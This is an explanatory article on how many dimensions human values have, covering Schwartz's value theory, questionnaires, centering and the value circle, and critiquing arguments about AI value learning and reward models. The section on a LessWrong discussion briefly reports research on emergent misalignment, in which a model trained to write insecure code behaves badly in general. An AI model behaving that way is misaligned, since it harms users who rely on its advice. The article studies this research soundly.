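# The dimensionality of human values and transfer between learned values

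## How values are measured and learned

Psychologists use "human values" to mean the broad goals that guide people's lives, such as security, equality, pleasure or success. People differ in how much weight they give each goal, and these weights are correlated. For example, someone who prizes obedience usually also prizes social order and cares less about adventure. The dimensionality of human values is the number of independent directions needed to describe these differences. If a few are enough, knowing some of a person's values should help predict many of the others. This interests people who build AI systems because a system that serves many users has little evidence about each of them.

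Suppose an AI assistant has helped a user plan a wedding, a funeral and several religious holidays, and has learned that the user values tradition. The user now asks whether to take a demanding job in a distant city, and how much of the signing bonus to give to a charity that works abroad. Good advice depends on the user's views on ambition, novelty and helping strangers, which haven't come up. The assistant can ask, assume the user is like the average person, or guess from the user's regard for tradition. Whether that guess would be more accurate than assuming the average is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what a value is and how it is measured.

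### What counts as a value

Most of the research uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a literature review, found it in 34 articles, more than any other model of values. Schwartz's 2003 chapter, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Almost any act serves some values and works against others, so the relative importance of those values guides what a person does. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but leave a person with less pleasure, independence and excitement.

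A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options, such as one job over another. Some older definitions treat values as preferences. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, quotes the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who defined a value as a "broad tendency to prefer certain states of affairs over others". Schwartz's account is based on desirability instead, and it allows a person to hold two values as equally important. Values and preferences differ widely in practice because people who share a value can want different things from it. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe a study in which participants in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom named situations where equality mattered. Their examples included treating all children alike, equal pay for women and ending racism, and it was rare for more than half of them to give the same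 example.

An attitude is a like or dislike of something in particular, such as mosquitoes or capitalism. Attitudes can be negative, whereas values are nearly always positive, and one attitude can rest on several values, so it is risky to infer values from opinions. Schwartz compared his ten values with a survey item on "giving the people more say in important government decisions". In most samples, the people who endorsed it prized independence and tolerance. In Israel, its strongest supporters prized conformity, security and tradition, so an assistant that inferred liberal values from their support would have been wrong. This may be because the government at the time was pursuing policies that conservative groups detested and felt they had no voice in.

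Moral principles overlap with values but don't include all of them. Moral principles concern right and wrong, as do many values. For example, a person may consider equality a duty. But the encyclopedia entry *Values* (2015) also counts priorities such as personal achievement versus the good of the group, and Schwartz's list includes wealth and pleasure, which few people would call obligations.

### The lists of ten and nineteen

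In 1931, Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport proposed the first psychological theory of values, which had six broad orientations. In the 1970s, Milton Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of 18 values each. Schwartz objected that Rokeach had picked the items without a theory and had left out tradition and power. Schwartz derived ten values from three needs that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate social life, and the need for groups to survive. He grouped them into four higher-order values and arranged them in a circle with compatible values side by side.

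In 2012 Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, cut the same ground into 19 narrower values.

| Higher-order value | Original value | Its goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
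| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
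| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The last two of the 19 values are face and humility. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Hedonism also crosses a border, belonging partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

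Measuring the parts of a value separately can matter a great deal. An earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany split security into its two parts and looked at how people judged the effects of immigration. Concern for the stability of society strongly predicted a belief that immigration does harm, but concern for one's own safety did not. For the user in the opening case, ambition belongs under achievement and novelty under stimulation. Helping strangers comes under universalism and helping friends and family under benevolence, so even proof that the user is generous at home would not settle the question about the foreign charity.

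### Two questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 to 7. Each value has a short gloss, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". People with little schooling found this abstract task hard, so Schwartz and coworkers wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes a person and asks "How much like you is this person?" One portrait begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and a high score on this portrait counts toward self-direction.

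Some respondents rate nearly everything as important, so researchers need to correct raw ratings before comparing people. They usually either control statistically for each person's average rating or subtract it, which is called centering. After centering, a rating of 5 for tradition becomes 0 for someone whose average is 5 and +2 for someone whose average is 3. Only the second person rates tradition higher than their other values on average.

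Short questionnaires are less reliable. The European Social Survey, a recurring study of attitudes across Europe, used a 21-portrait version in its first eleven rounds, with two portraits for most values. One tradition portrait was about following customs and the other about being modest. Schwartz reports that across 11,128 people in six countries, these two items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.39. (Alpha measures how closely a scale's items rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1.) A high tradition score could come from a devout person or an unassuming one, which is why the list of 19 treats humility as a separate value. The revised questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each narrow value. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority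 of groups.

The Survey's twelfth round, in 2025–26, introduced 20 new one-sentence portraits, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. The four that bear on the opening case are about following traditions, being very successful, having all sorts of new experiences, and wanting justice for everyone, "even people they don't know". In trial interviews, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they are at present, and the designers added the word "now" to the instructions.

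### Correlation, component and factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two ratings go together across people. At 1 they rise and fall in perfect step, at −1 one rises exactly as the other falls, and at 0 neither helps to predict the other in a straight-line way. Take four invented people:

| | Tradition | Following rules | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 1 |
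| Ben | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Dan | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Tradition and rules correlate at 0.80 here, and each correlates with novelty at −0.95. So most of the variation across the three columns reflects a single contrast, between Ana and Ben on one side and Chloe and Dan on the other.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation among people as a single sum can. For this table, the weights are proportional to 3 for tradition, 3 for rules and −4 for novelty, and the resulting score captures 94 percent of the variation. But it gives Ana and Ben the same value, so a score that summarizes the group well can still omit what matters most about a particular person. Telling Ana and Ben apart requires a second component, tradition minus rules, which captures the remaining 6 percent.

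A factor is a supposed hidden trait that produces the ratings, such as attachment to the established order, whereas a component only summarizes them. Each rating equals the factor times a number called the rating's loading, plus a remainder specific to that rating. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two ratings equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. A researcher can specify in advance which items should load on which factor and check whether the real correlations fit. Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values this way on 6,059 people in ten countries.

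Real correlations are much weaker than those in the toy table. Schwartz gave both questionnaires to Israeli students and corrected for average ratings. Tradition scores from the portraits correlated with the survey's scores for achievement at −0.35, stimulation at −0.16 and universalism at 0.19. Tradition scores from the survey correlated with the portraits' scores for the same three values at −0.32, −0.24 and −0.01.

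So the assistant has some reason to lower its estimate of the user's ambition and a little reason to lower its estimate of the user's taste for novelty. It has almost no evidence about how much the user values helping strangers, since the small positive correlation disappears when a different questionnaire is used. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation among people (the square of 0.35). This is partly due to measurement noise, since the two questionnaires' scores for tradition itself correlated at just 0.50. The correction for average ratings also pushes correlations in the negative direction, because anything a person rates above their own average must be balanced by something rated below it.

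### How a machine learns preferences from comparisons

An assistant can rarely give its users a questionnaire, but one alternative is to look for values in text. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a classifier on 44,758 sentences labeled for the 19 values. Such a classifier can identify that a sentence expresses tradition, but it can't measure how much the writer would give up for tradition.

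Comparisons get closer to that. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a reward model, which takes in a response and puts out a number, r, for how good it is. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

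P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A. The function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and large differences give values near 0 or 1.

Suppose a user wants a wedding toast. Draft A uses a family blessing and draft B a comic routine, and the model scores them at 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82 percent chance that the user picks A. Training then adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the draft the user didn't pick. The adjustment widens the gap in proportion to 0.18 if the user picks A, and narrows it in proportion to 0.82 if the user picks B. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the choices as closely as they can.

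The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. A reward model, like a centered questionnaire, therefore measures relative standing, not the absolute level of caring. A harder problem is that the data record the user's choices without the reasons for them. The user may have chosen the blessing out of respect for custom, because it was shorter, or because the jokes were bad. A single pair cannot separate these reasons. We need a series of comparisons in which tradition varies independently of length and quality to tell whether a value explains the choices, rather than incidental features of the drafts.

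### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer, in the broadest sense, occurs when learning or changing one value affects predictions about another value or how that other value is expressed. It can be positive, negative or absent. The word covers three different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

In the opening case, the assistant infers the rest of a user's values from one known value, and the user's values do not change. Correlations across people are the right evidence for this inference, which should be tested by whether it predicts the user's values better than assuming they are average.

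An essay might persuade someone to care more about tradition, and an engineer can alter a language model's internal activity to make it express one value more. Correlations across people cannot show whether such a change also affects other values, because a third factor can influence several values at once. In an Italian sample of 5,867 people, Schwartz found that older respondents rated tradition higher (a correlation of 0.26) and stimulation lower (−0.29). Age by itself would therefore produce a correlation of about −0.08 between the two values, even if persuading someone to value tradition had no effect on how much they value stimulation. Testing for an effect requires experiments that change one value and measure the others. According to Hanel and colleagues, some experiments on human participants have done this and found that neighbouring values shifted in the same direction as the target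 and opposed values shifted the other way.

In the remaining kind of transfer, training a model on one value domain improves its performance on another. A value domain is a set of values that serve the same motive, such as benevolence or tradition, and that researchers measure or teach as a unit. For example, a developer might train a reward model or a language model only on comparisons about benevolence, then test it on dilemmas about tradition. Success would show that the training had carried over to the new domain, but not that the model could work out an individual user's values, because a model can get better at tradition dilemmas in general and still be unable to distinguish one user's values from another's.

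## What it means for values to be low-dimensional

An assistant that estimates a user's ambition from their regard for tradition assumes that values are low-dimensional, meaning that a few dimensions can replace many. People use "low-dimensional" to make at least four different claims, and often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

| Claim | What has to be small | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
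| People differ in few ways | The number of independent directions in which value ratings vary from person to person | Find the components or factors in many people's ratings |
| Users share a few reward functions | The number of reward functions that, mixed in different proportions, give every user's reward | Fit the mixtures and predict choices that users have not yet made |
| Values have a short description | The length of a complete statement of what people value | Write one, or estimate how much a learner has to store |
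| A model uses few internal directions | The number of directions in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that control how it expresses values | Change those directions and observe the output |

### How the claims come apart

The claim that people differ in few ways concerns only the variation between them. Schwartz's value circle involves such a claim. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* describes the circle as having two perpendicular dimensions. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence.

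Counting dimensions by how people's ratings vary leaves out anything that everyone values equally. If every person in a survey rates benevolence at 6, the ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything or contribute to any principal component, and benevolence adds no dimensions. But a full account of benevolence would still be very long, because it would have to cover when to lie to a sick friend, how much parents owe their grown children, and thousands of other cases.

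Average value rankings are fairly similar across cultures. *Value hierarchies across cultures* compares average rankings from 13 nations, and from schoolteachers and college students in more than 50. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked as most important, and power, tradition and stimulation as least important. An assistant could use this ranking to predict much of what people want, but not how one user differs from another.

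Conversely, preferences with a very short description can have a very large number of dimensions. Suppose a thousand families each want a cash prize to go to themselves. "Favor your own family" describes all of their preferences in four words. But in a table with a row for each family and a column for each possible winner, each row has a 1 in that family's own column and 0 everywhere else, so reproducing the table takes about a thousand separate reward functions.

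Sharing a few reward functions means that the reward of user u for a response y is a weighted sum:

r_u(y) = w_u1 · r_1(y) + w_u2 · r_2(y) + … + w_uK · r_K(y).

The K functions r_1 to r_K are the same for everyone, and only the weights w differ between users. Low-rank reward models rely on this assumption, and they need much less data if it holds. A thousand users and 10,000 responses make 10 million scores. With five shared functions, all of these scores can be computed from 5,000 weights and 50,000 response scores. The shared functions don't have to be simple, and each could be a large neural network.

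People's ratings of values can differ in only a few ways even when predicting their choices takes many reward functions, or the reverse can be true. Hanel and colleagues report that two people who give equality the same rating may have different situations in mind, so they may choose different responses. Conversely, if an assistant writes only wedding toasts and its users choose by length and humor, two reward functions will predict their choices, however many ways their values differ.

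The number of directions a language model uses to represent values is a fact about the model, and it may not match the number of ways people's values vary. A model might have a single direction for approval and disapproval even if its users disagree in a hundred independent ways. It could also use many directions for a rule that fits in one sentence, such as a ban on charging interest, if it has memorized the rule case by case for mortgages, credit cards and pawnshops.

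### The bottleneck argument

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, combines several of these claims in one argument. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* responds to the common worry that human values are too complicated and inconsistent for a machine to learn. Its writer had spent a few hours on the question and was "confident in the direction, not confident in the numbers". The argument has five steps:

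1. Evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of narrow channels, which lets a tiny genetic change alter behavior locally.
2. Many things can matter to a person, but they drive behavior only through the few signals, k in number, that these channels carry.
3. A machine that infers values from behavior needs more examples as k grows. The number is hopeless at k = 1000 and may be manageable at k = 10.
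4. Compression loses information, which produces inconsistency. So the inconsistency of human values is a sign of compression, and compression makes values easier to learn.
5. Machines can learn human values, and developers can align AI systems with them, only because of this bottleneck.

The writer does not commit to particular channels but has in mind the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who describes a "steering system" in the brain stem that supplies innate drives.

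The step about inconsistency is weak because hundreds of separate, conflicting values would produce inconsistency, as compression would. The post also opens with a contrast to imagined values that are coherent, explicit, stable and high-dimensional. One commenter objected that simple values can be coherent, explicit and stable too.

Most of the argument's strength comes from the claim about how many examples a machine needs, the only step supported by a calculation.

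### The Abbeel–Ng bound

The calculation uses a theorem from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). The paper presents a method for a machine to learn a task, such as driving, from an expert's demonstrations when nobody can write down the reward. The method assumes that each situation s has k known features, φ(s), with values between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be whether the car is in the right lane and another whether it has just hit something. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where the weights w are unknown but their absolute values add up to at most 1. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less, so the learner in effect looks about 10 steps ahead when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99.

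The learner watches m demonstrations and estimates the expert's average discounted total for each feature. It then searches for a way of acting that produces about the same totals. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches all k totals earns about the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner will fall short of the expert by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

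m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ).

The post sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. For k = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is 20 divided by 0.0001, or 200,000. The logarithm of 400 is about 6, so the formula gives about 1.2 million demonstrations. The other cases work out as follows:

| | k = 10 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

In both rows, a thousand features take 177 times as many demonstrations as ten features. The post rounds this to about 200 and concludes that if we need at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

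But the post treats the theorem's number of demonstrations as necessary, when the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer. One used a simulated grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, for which the formula gives about a billion demonstrations at the post's settings. The learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for the learner to imitate each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

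The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10 percent tolerance. In the theorem, ε is an amount of total discounted reward, which can reach 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An ε of 0.1 is therefore 1 percent of the maximum in the table's γ = 0.9 row and 0.1 percent in its γ = 0.99 row. With a tolerance of 10 percent of the maximum, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand, at either value of γ.

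Even the ratio of 177 depends on a step in the proof that later work avoids. Abbeel and Ng require the combined error across all k totals to be small, measured as a straight-line distance. To guarantee this, each total has to be √k times more accurate, which takes k times as much data. But the weights add up to at most 1, so if every total is within some distance of the truth, the reward is within that distance too. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, obtained a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

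m ≥ [2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. At γ = 0.9 and the post's other settings, this gives about 1.1 million demonstrations for ten features and 1.9 million for a thousand. The ratio falls from 177 to 1.8. Syed and Schapire proved this for a different algorithm but believed that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's. So the calculation gives almost no reason to think that a machine could learn ten-dimensional values but not thousand-dimensional ones.

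Two assumptions limit what either bound can show about human values. First, the features are known in advance, so the formulas cover the data needed to weigh tradition against novelty but not the data needed to learn what tradition is. Second, the learner only has to match the expert's performance on the demonstrated task. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward function. A machine could therefore imitate a user's holiday planning very well but be wrong about the reasons behind it, and that error would matter as soon as the user asked about a job or a charity.

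### Elephants and innate rewards

A commenter on the post offered further evidence that values are low-dimensional. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. One or a few internal directions often control this change, which suggested to the commenter that a very small part of the model's activity underlies its grasp of morality.

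Another commenter replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too. You still couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number, because the direction relies on information about elephants stored in the rest of the model. The same is true of a direction that represents goodness, so the number of directions doesn't determine how much data a learner needs to learn what goodness is.

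Measurements of ordinary tasks support this objection. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of models' activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Across tasks that included sorting news stories, it was often between 5 and 38, in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Activations in language models therefore normally vary in few directions, and finding the same for values does not show that values are unusually simple.

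The objection also applies to the post's remarks on constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from the feedback of an AI system that applies written principles. The post suggests that low-dimensional values could explain why this works better than expected. But a short list of principles may be enough because the model has already read a great deal about honesty and harm. The list could then refer briefly to complex concepts the model has already learned, as the word "elephant" does for a reader who knows what an elephant is.

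The reader who had brought up emergent misalignment largely agreed that the direction gives only a degree of goodness and that the content lies in the weights it acts on. But the reader argued that this content can't be enormous, because a model with 8 billion parameters stores it, along with everything else it has learned, in about 8 gigabytes. The reader then imagined listing possible actions, recording how good people consider each one, and running a principal component analysis. General goodness would probably be the first component, and the reader guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation.

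Nobody in the discussion had data for this guess. The 8-gigabyte limit is also very loose, since 8 gigabytes could hold the text of thousands of books. And even if ten components explained 95 percent of the variation, the remaining 5 percent could matter a great deal, as with the difference between Ana and Ben.

A commenter raised a separate objection about evolution, arguing that the simple innate rewards carried by the channels in the post do not limit the complexity of the values people learn from them. An AI system trained with a simple loss function (the formula that measures its errors) can still learn complicated things from complicated data, and human brains may do the same. For example, the drive to win other people's approval is simple, but a child who follows it will learn the local table manners, funeral customs and religious rules. The commenter added that any effective learner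 has to favor simple solutions, so human values might be fairly simple even without a genetic bottleneck.

An earlier essay, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), similarly describes values as mainly linguistic concepts that people learn from experience, especially from language, and that become tied to behavior partly through simple reward signals. The essay is speculative, and its writer expected to be wrong about many of the details.

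One reply to these objections granted that the description length of each dimension could be high, "but not arbitrarily high." The post's writer also called the conclusion "only an architectural claim" that evolved creatures with limited resources pass their goals through a narrow channel. An AI system might have no such channel, which could make its values harder to infer. This version is easier to defend, but it is a claim about innate signals. A brain could have ten innate signals and learn values that vary in far more than ten ways, so the replies don't show that a narrow channel implies low-dimensional values.

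### What the experiments measure

Neither of the two experiments the post cites measures how people differ. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 550,000 comparisons between responses. For each comparison, they subtracted a model's internal representation of the rejected response from its representation of the chosen one. They then computed the principal components of these differences and tested the first 100 as reward functions. Most of the best ones were among the first 40.

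This is some evidence that a modest number of reward functions can cover many qualities of a response, but it doesn't support a number as low as ten. In one of the models, the 37th direction best predicted judgments of linguistic creativity. The comparisons also pooled judgments from many human raters and an AI system, so the components describe how responses differ from each other. A study of how people differ has to keep each person's answers separate, as the value questionnaires do.

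The other experiment, in *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), compared a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Copying activations from the trained version into the original made the original favor the responses that people preferred, and copying just four components of those activations had almost the same effect. The experiment used 80 pairs of responses and one pair of models. It tested only the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, so it can't show how many separate values the model represents.

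*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) found that three copies of a model, each trained on a different kind of harmful advice, relied partly on the same internal components. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) extracted internal directions for 20 values and compared the similarities between them with the value circle. The correlation was as high as 0.51 with one method and close to zero with some others. These results can help predict what happens when an engineer changes a model, but they are not evidence about how many ways its users differ.

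The post proposes its own test for people, which is to have someone make many comparisons that involve values and track how well a model predicts their next choice. If the person's values have about ten dimensions, accuracy should climb quickly and then level off, with an elbow in the curve at about 150 comparisons. For k dimensions, the post puts the elbow between k log k and k², up to constant factors. These are 23 and 100 for k = 10, so the figure of 150 depends on a constant that the post doesn't give. An elbow would also be hard to interpret, because a predictor that can only mix five reward functions will level off early even if the person has hundreds of values.

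Studies of personalized reward models come closest to running this test. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that two shared reward functions work slightly better than one, and that the exact number matters little after that. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to 140 users, then adapted it to each of 60 new users with 5, 10, 25 or 50 of that user's comparisons. Adapting never did better than treating a new user like everyone else, and with 5 comparisons it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Personal data didn't help even for users with more than 200 comparisons, well past the proposed elbow.

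So the curve never rose and had no elbow. The method could detect strong individual differences, since its accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83 when Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement between two groups of users in a second dataset. They caution that real preferences could be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form the method can't detect. The comparisons also came from general preference data, whereas the post's test requires questions about values.

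## The circle of values and rival counts of dimensions

Value questionnaires provide the most direct evidence on how many ways people's values differ. Their best-known result is Schwartz's value circle, which researchers usually describe as having two dimensions. Others have counted three, four, five or more, sometimes from the same survey answers.

### From ratings to a circle

In Schwartz's theory, acting on one value can help or hinder the pursuit of another. Someone who avoids risks for the sake of security also gives up new experiences, so security conflicts with stimulation. Self-direction and stimulation both draw people toward new experiences, so a person can pursue them together. Schwartz used such conflicts and compatibilities to predict a circular order of ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, and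 security.

To test the order, researchers ask many people to rate the values and compute the correlation between every pair, which gives 45 correlations for ten values. They then use multidimensional scaling, which places each value as a point on a map so that strongly correlated values are close together. Most use the ordinal version, which uses only the rank order of the correlations. The pair with the highest correlation should be closest, the next pair second closest, and so on. Stress measures the remaining mismatch and is 0 for a perfect match.

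Schwartz and Bilsky used maps like these in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) and found the same seven types of value in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States as in earlier samples from Germany and Israel. Schwartz extended the work to 20 countries in *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992) and concluded that two basic dimensions organize people's values. He had also proposed an eleventh type of value, spirituality, but it did not form a separate group.

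Calling a circular map of values a circumplex adds the claim that the correlation between two values depends on the angle between them. The correlation is highest for neighbors and falls as the angle grows to 180 degrees, where it can be negative, zero or positive. In the strict version, the values are also equally spaced. Schwartz made a claim only about their order, so psychologists call his model a quasi-circumplex.

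### A worked example

Suppose ten values are equally spaced, 36 degrees apart, and the correlation between any two of them is

r = 0.1 + 0.4 · cos(angle).

The numbers are invented, but they show what a perfect circle implies. For tradition, they work out as follows:

| Value | Angle from tradition | Correlation with tradition | Correlation after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, conformity | 36° | 0.42 | 0.32 |
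| Universalism, security | 72° | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Self-direction, power | 108° | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Stimulation, achievement | 144° | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| Hedonism | 180° | −0.30 | −0.53 |

Ratings with this pattern could arise if each person's rating of value i were a sum of four parts:

rating = L + a · cos(θ_i) + b · sin(θ_i) + s_i.

L is the person's general level, which is high for someone who rates everything as important. a and b give the person's position relative to the circle, θ_i is the angle of the value, and s_i is specific to how that person regards that one value. If b is 0 and a is large, the person's ratings form a wave around the circle, highest at 0 degrees and lowest at 180.

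A principal component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. Each of the ten ratings has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues sum to 10. The component for general level has an eigenvalue of 1.5, the sum of any row of the full correlation table: 1 for the value's correlation with itself, plus 0.42, 0.22, −0.02 and −0.22 twice each, minus 0.30. The two components for the circle have eigenvalues of 2.5 each, and the other seven have 0.5 each. So the circle captures 50 percent of the variance, the general level 15 percent, and differences specific to single values the remaining 35 percent.

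These figures slightly overstate the importance of the circle, because every component also includes 0.5 of the value-specific variance. In the formula, the circle accounts for 40 percent of the variance of each rating, the general level for 10 percent and the specific part for 50 percent. So even if the circle were perfect, knowing everyone's exact position on it would leave 60 percent of the variance in their ratings of tradition unexplained.

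The example also shows how one table can give different counts of dimensions. A common rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component captures more variance than a single rating does. That rule gives three dimensions here, but a map of the correlations needs only two.

### What centering removes

In the example, subtracting each person's average removes only the general component. This lowers every variance and covariance (the unscaled form of a correlation) by 0.15. Each variance falls from 1 to 0.85, and the covariance between opposite values falls from −0.30 to −0.45. Dividing −0.45 by 0.85 gives their new correlation, −0.53. The circle's share of the remaining variance rises to 59 percent.

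Centering creates some of this extra opposition, because it forces the correlations among ten values to average about −0.11. After centering, ten unrelated values would all appear slightly opposed to one another.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centered ratings in six samples, one of which covered 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The first component accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the variance, far more than the 15 percent in the example. In every sample, people's scores on this component correlated with their average ratings at 0.978 or higher, so centering is nearly the same as deleting the largest component.

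In the European sample, 98 percent of the correlations among the ten values were positive, and they ranged from −0.04 to 0.57. The formula r = 0.30 + 0.34 · cos(angle) reproduces that range, though the fit is rough because real values are not equally spaced. Under this formula, the general level accounts for 34 percent of the variance, the same share Borg and Bardi found for the first component. The circle accounts for 41 percent and single values for 25 percent. Opposite values correlate at −0.04 before centering and at −0.57 afterward, so people who rate power highly rate universalism about the same as others do, but they rate it much lower relative to their other values than others do.

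Centering has a similar effect on the correlations between values and personality traits. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 when researchers had centered the ratings and at −0.25 when they had not.

Centering also makes the maps rounder. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, centered ratings gave lower stress than raw ratings in all six samples (0.045 against 0.101 in the European sample). But when the program could put the points anywhere, raw ratings fitted slightly better in every sample, so the rounder shape is not evidence that centering removes only noise.

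Whether it does depends on what the average rating means. Schwartz thinks it reflects how people use the scale, including acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Personality research gives this some support. Among people with little formal education, the five standard personality traits did not appear in raw ratings but appeared clearly in ratings corrected for each person's average.

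Borg and Bardi argue that a person's average rating partly reflects a real difference, because some people are more guided by values than others. In the European survey, the average value rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.21 with optimism and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only 0.11 with being religious and 0.07 with attending services. Centering also weakened a link the theory would suggest, lowering the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11.

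This evidence is suggestive at best. A person who agrees with everything would also agree with "I am always optimistic about my future." The answers to the question about direction in life ran from "not at all" to "completely", so a tendency to agree can't explain that result. A habit of choosing the flattering end of a scale could.

Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, tested centering on simulated data, where the true scores are known. Centering recovered those scores more accurately when all the ratings shared a common factor, except when the true values were consistently and positively correlated. It helps if a person's average rating is noise, but can do harm if some people really do care more about everything. Since researchers rarely know which is the case, Rudnev concluded that no general advice is possible.

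Whether a user's general level across all values matters to an AI assistant depends on the task. When the choice is between a wedding toast that honors tradition and one that is new and surprising, the general level cancels out, because only the difference between the two values matters. The general level could matter when the choice is between following any value and saving money or effort.

### Whether the circle exists inside each person

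A pattern across people may not hold within any one person. People who exercise a lot have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, yet anyone's heart rate rises during exercise. Similarly, power and universalism could be opposed across a population without anyone feeling a conflict between them. Schwartz's theory is about the conflict a person experiences, so testing it requires evidence from within individuals.

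One approach, called unfolding, puts people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. It does not assume that the values form a circle. Borg and Bardi report that in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, centered ratings produced two-dimensional maps with the values in a circle and the people scattered inside it.

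Among 69 students in Britain, a two-dimensional map of raw ratings showed no circle. With a third dimension, the values formed an almost perfectly flat circle, and the people were spread out above and below it. The lower a person's average rating, the farther that person was from the plane of the circle (a correlation of −0.84). The other four samples gave similar results, so the third dimension consists almost entirely of the average rating that centering removes.

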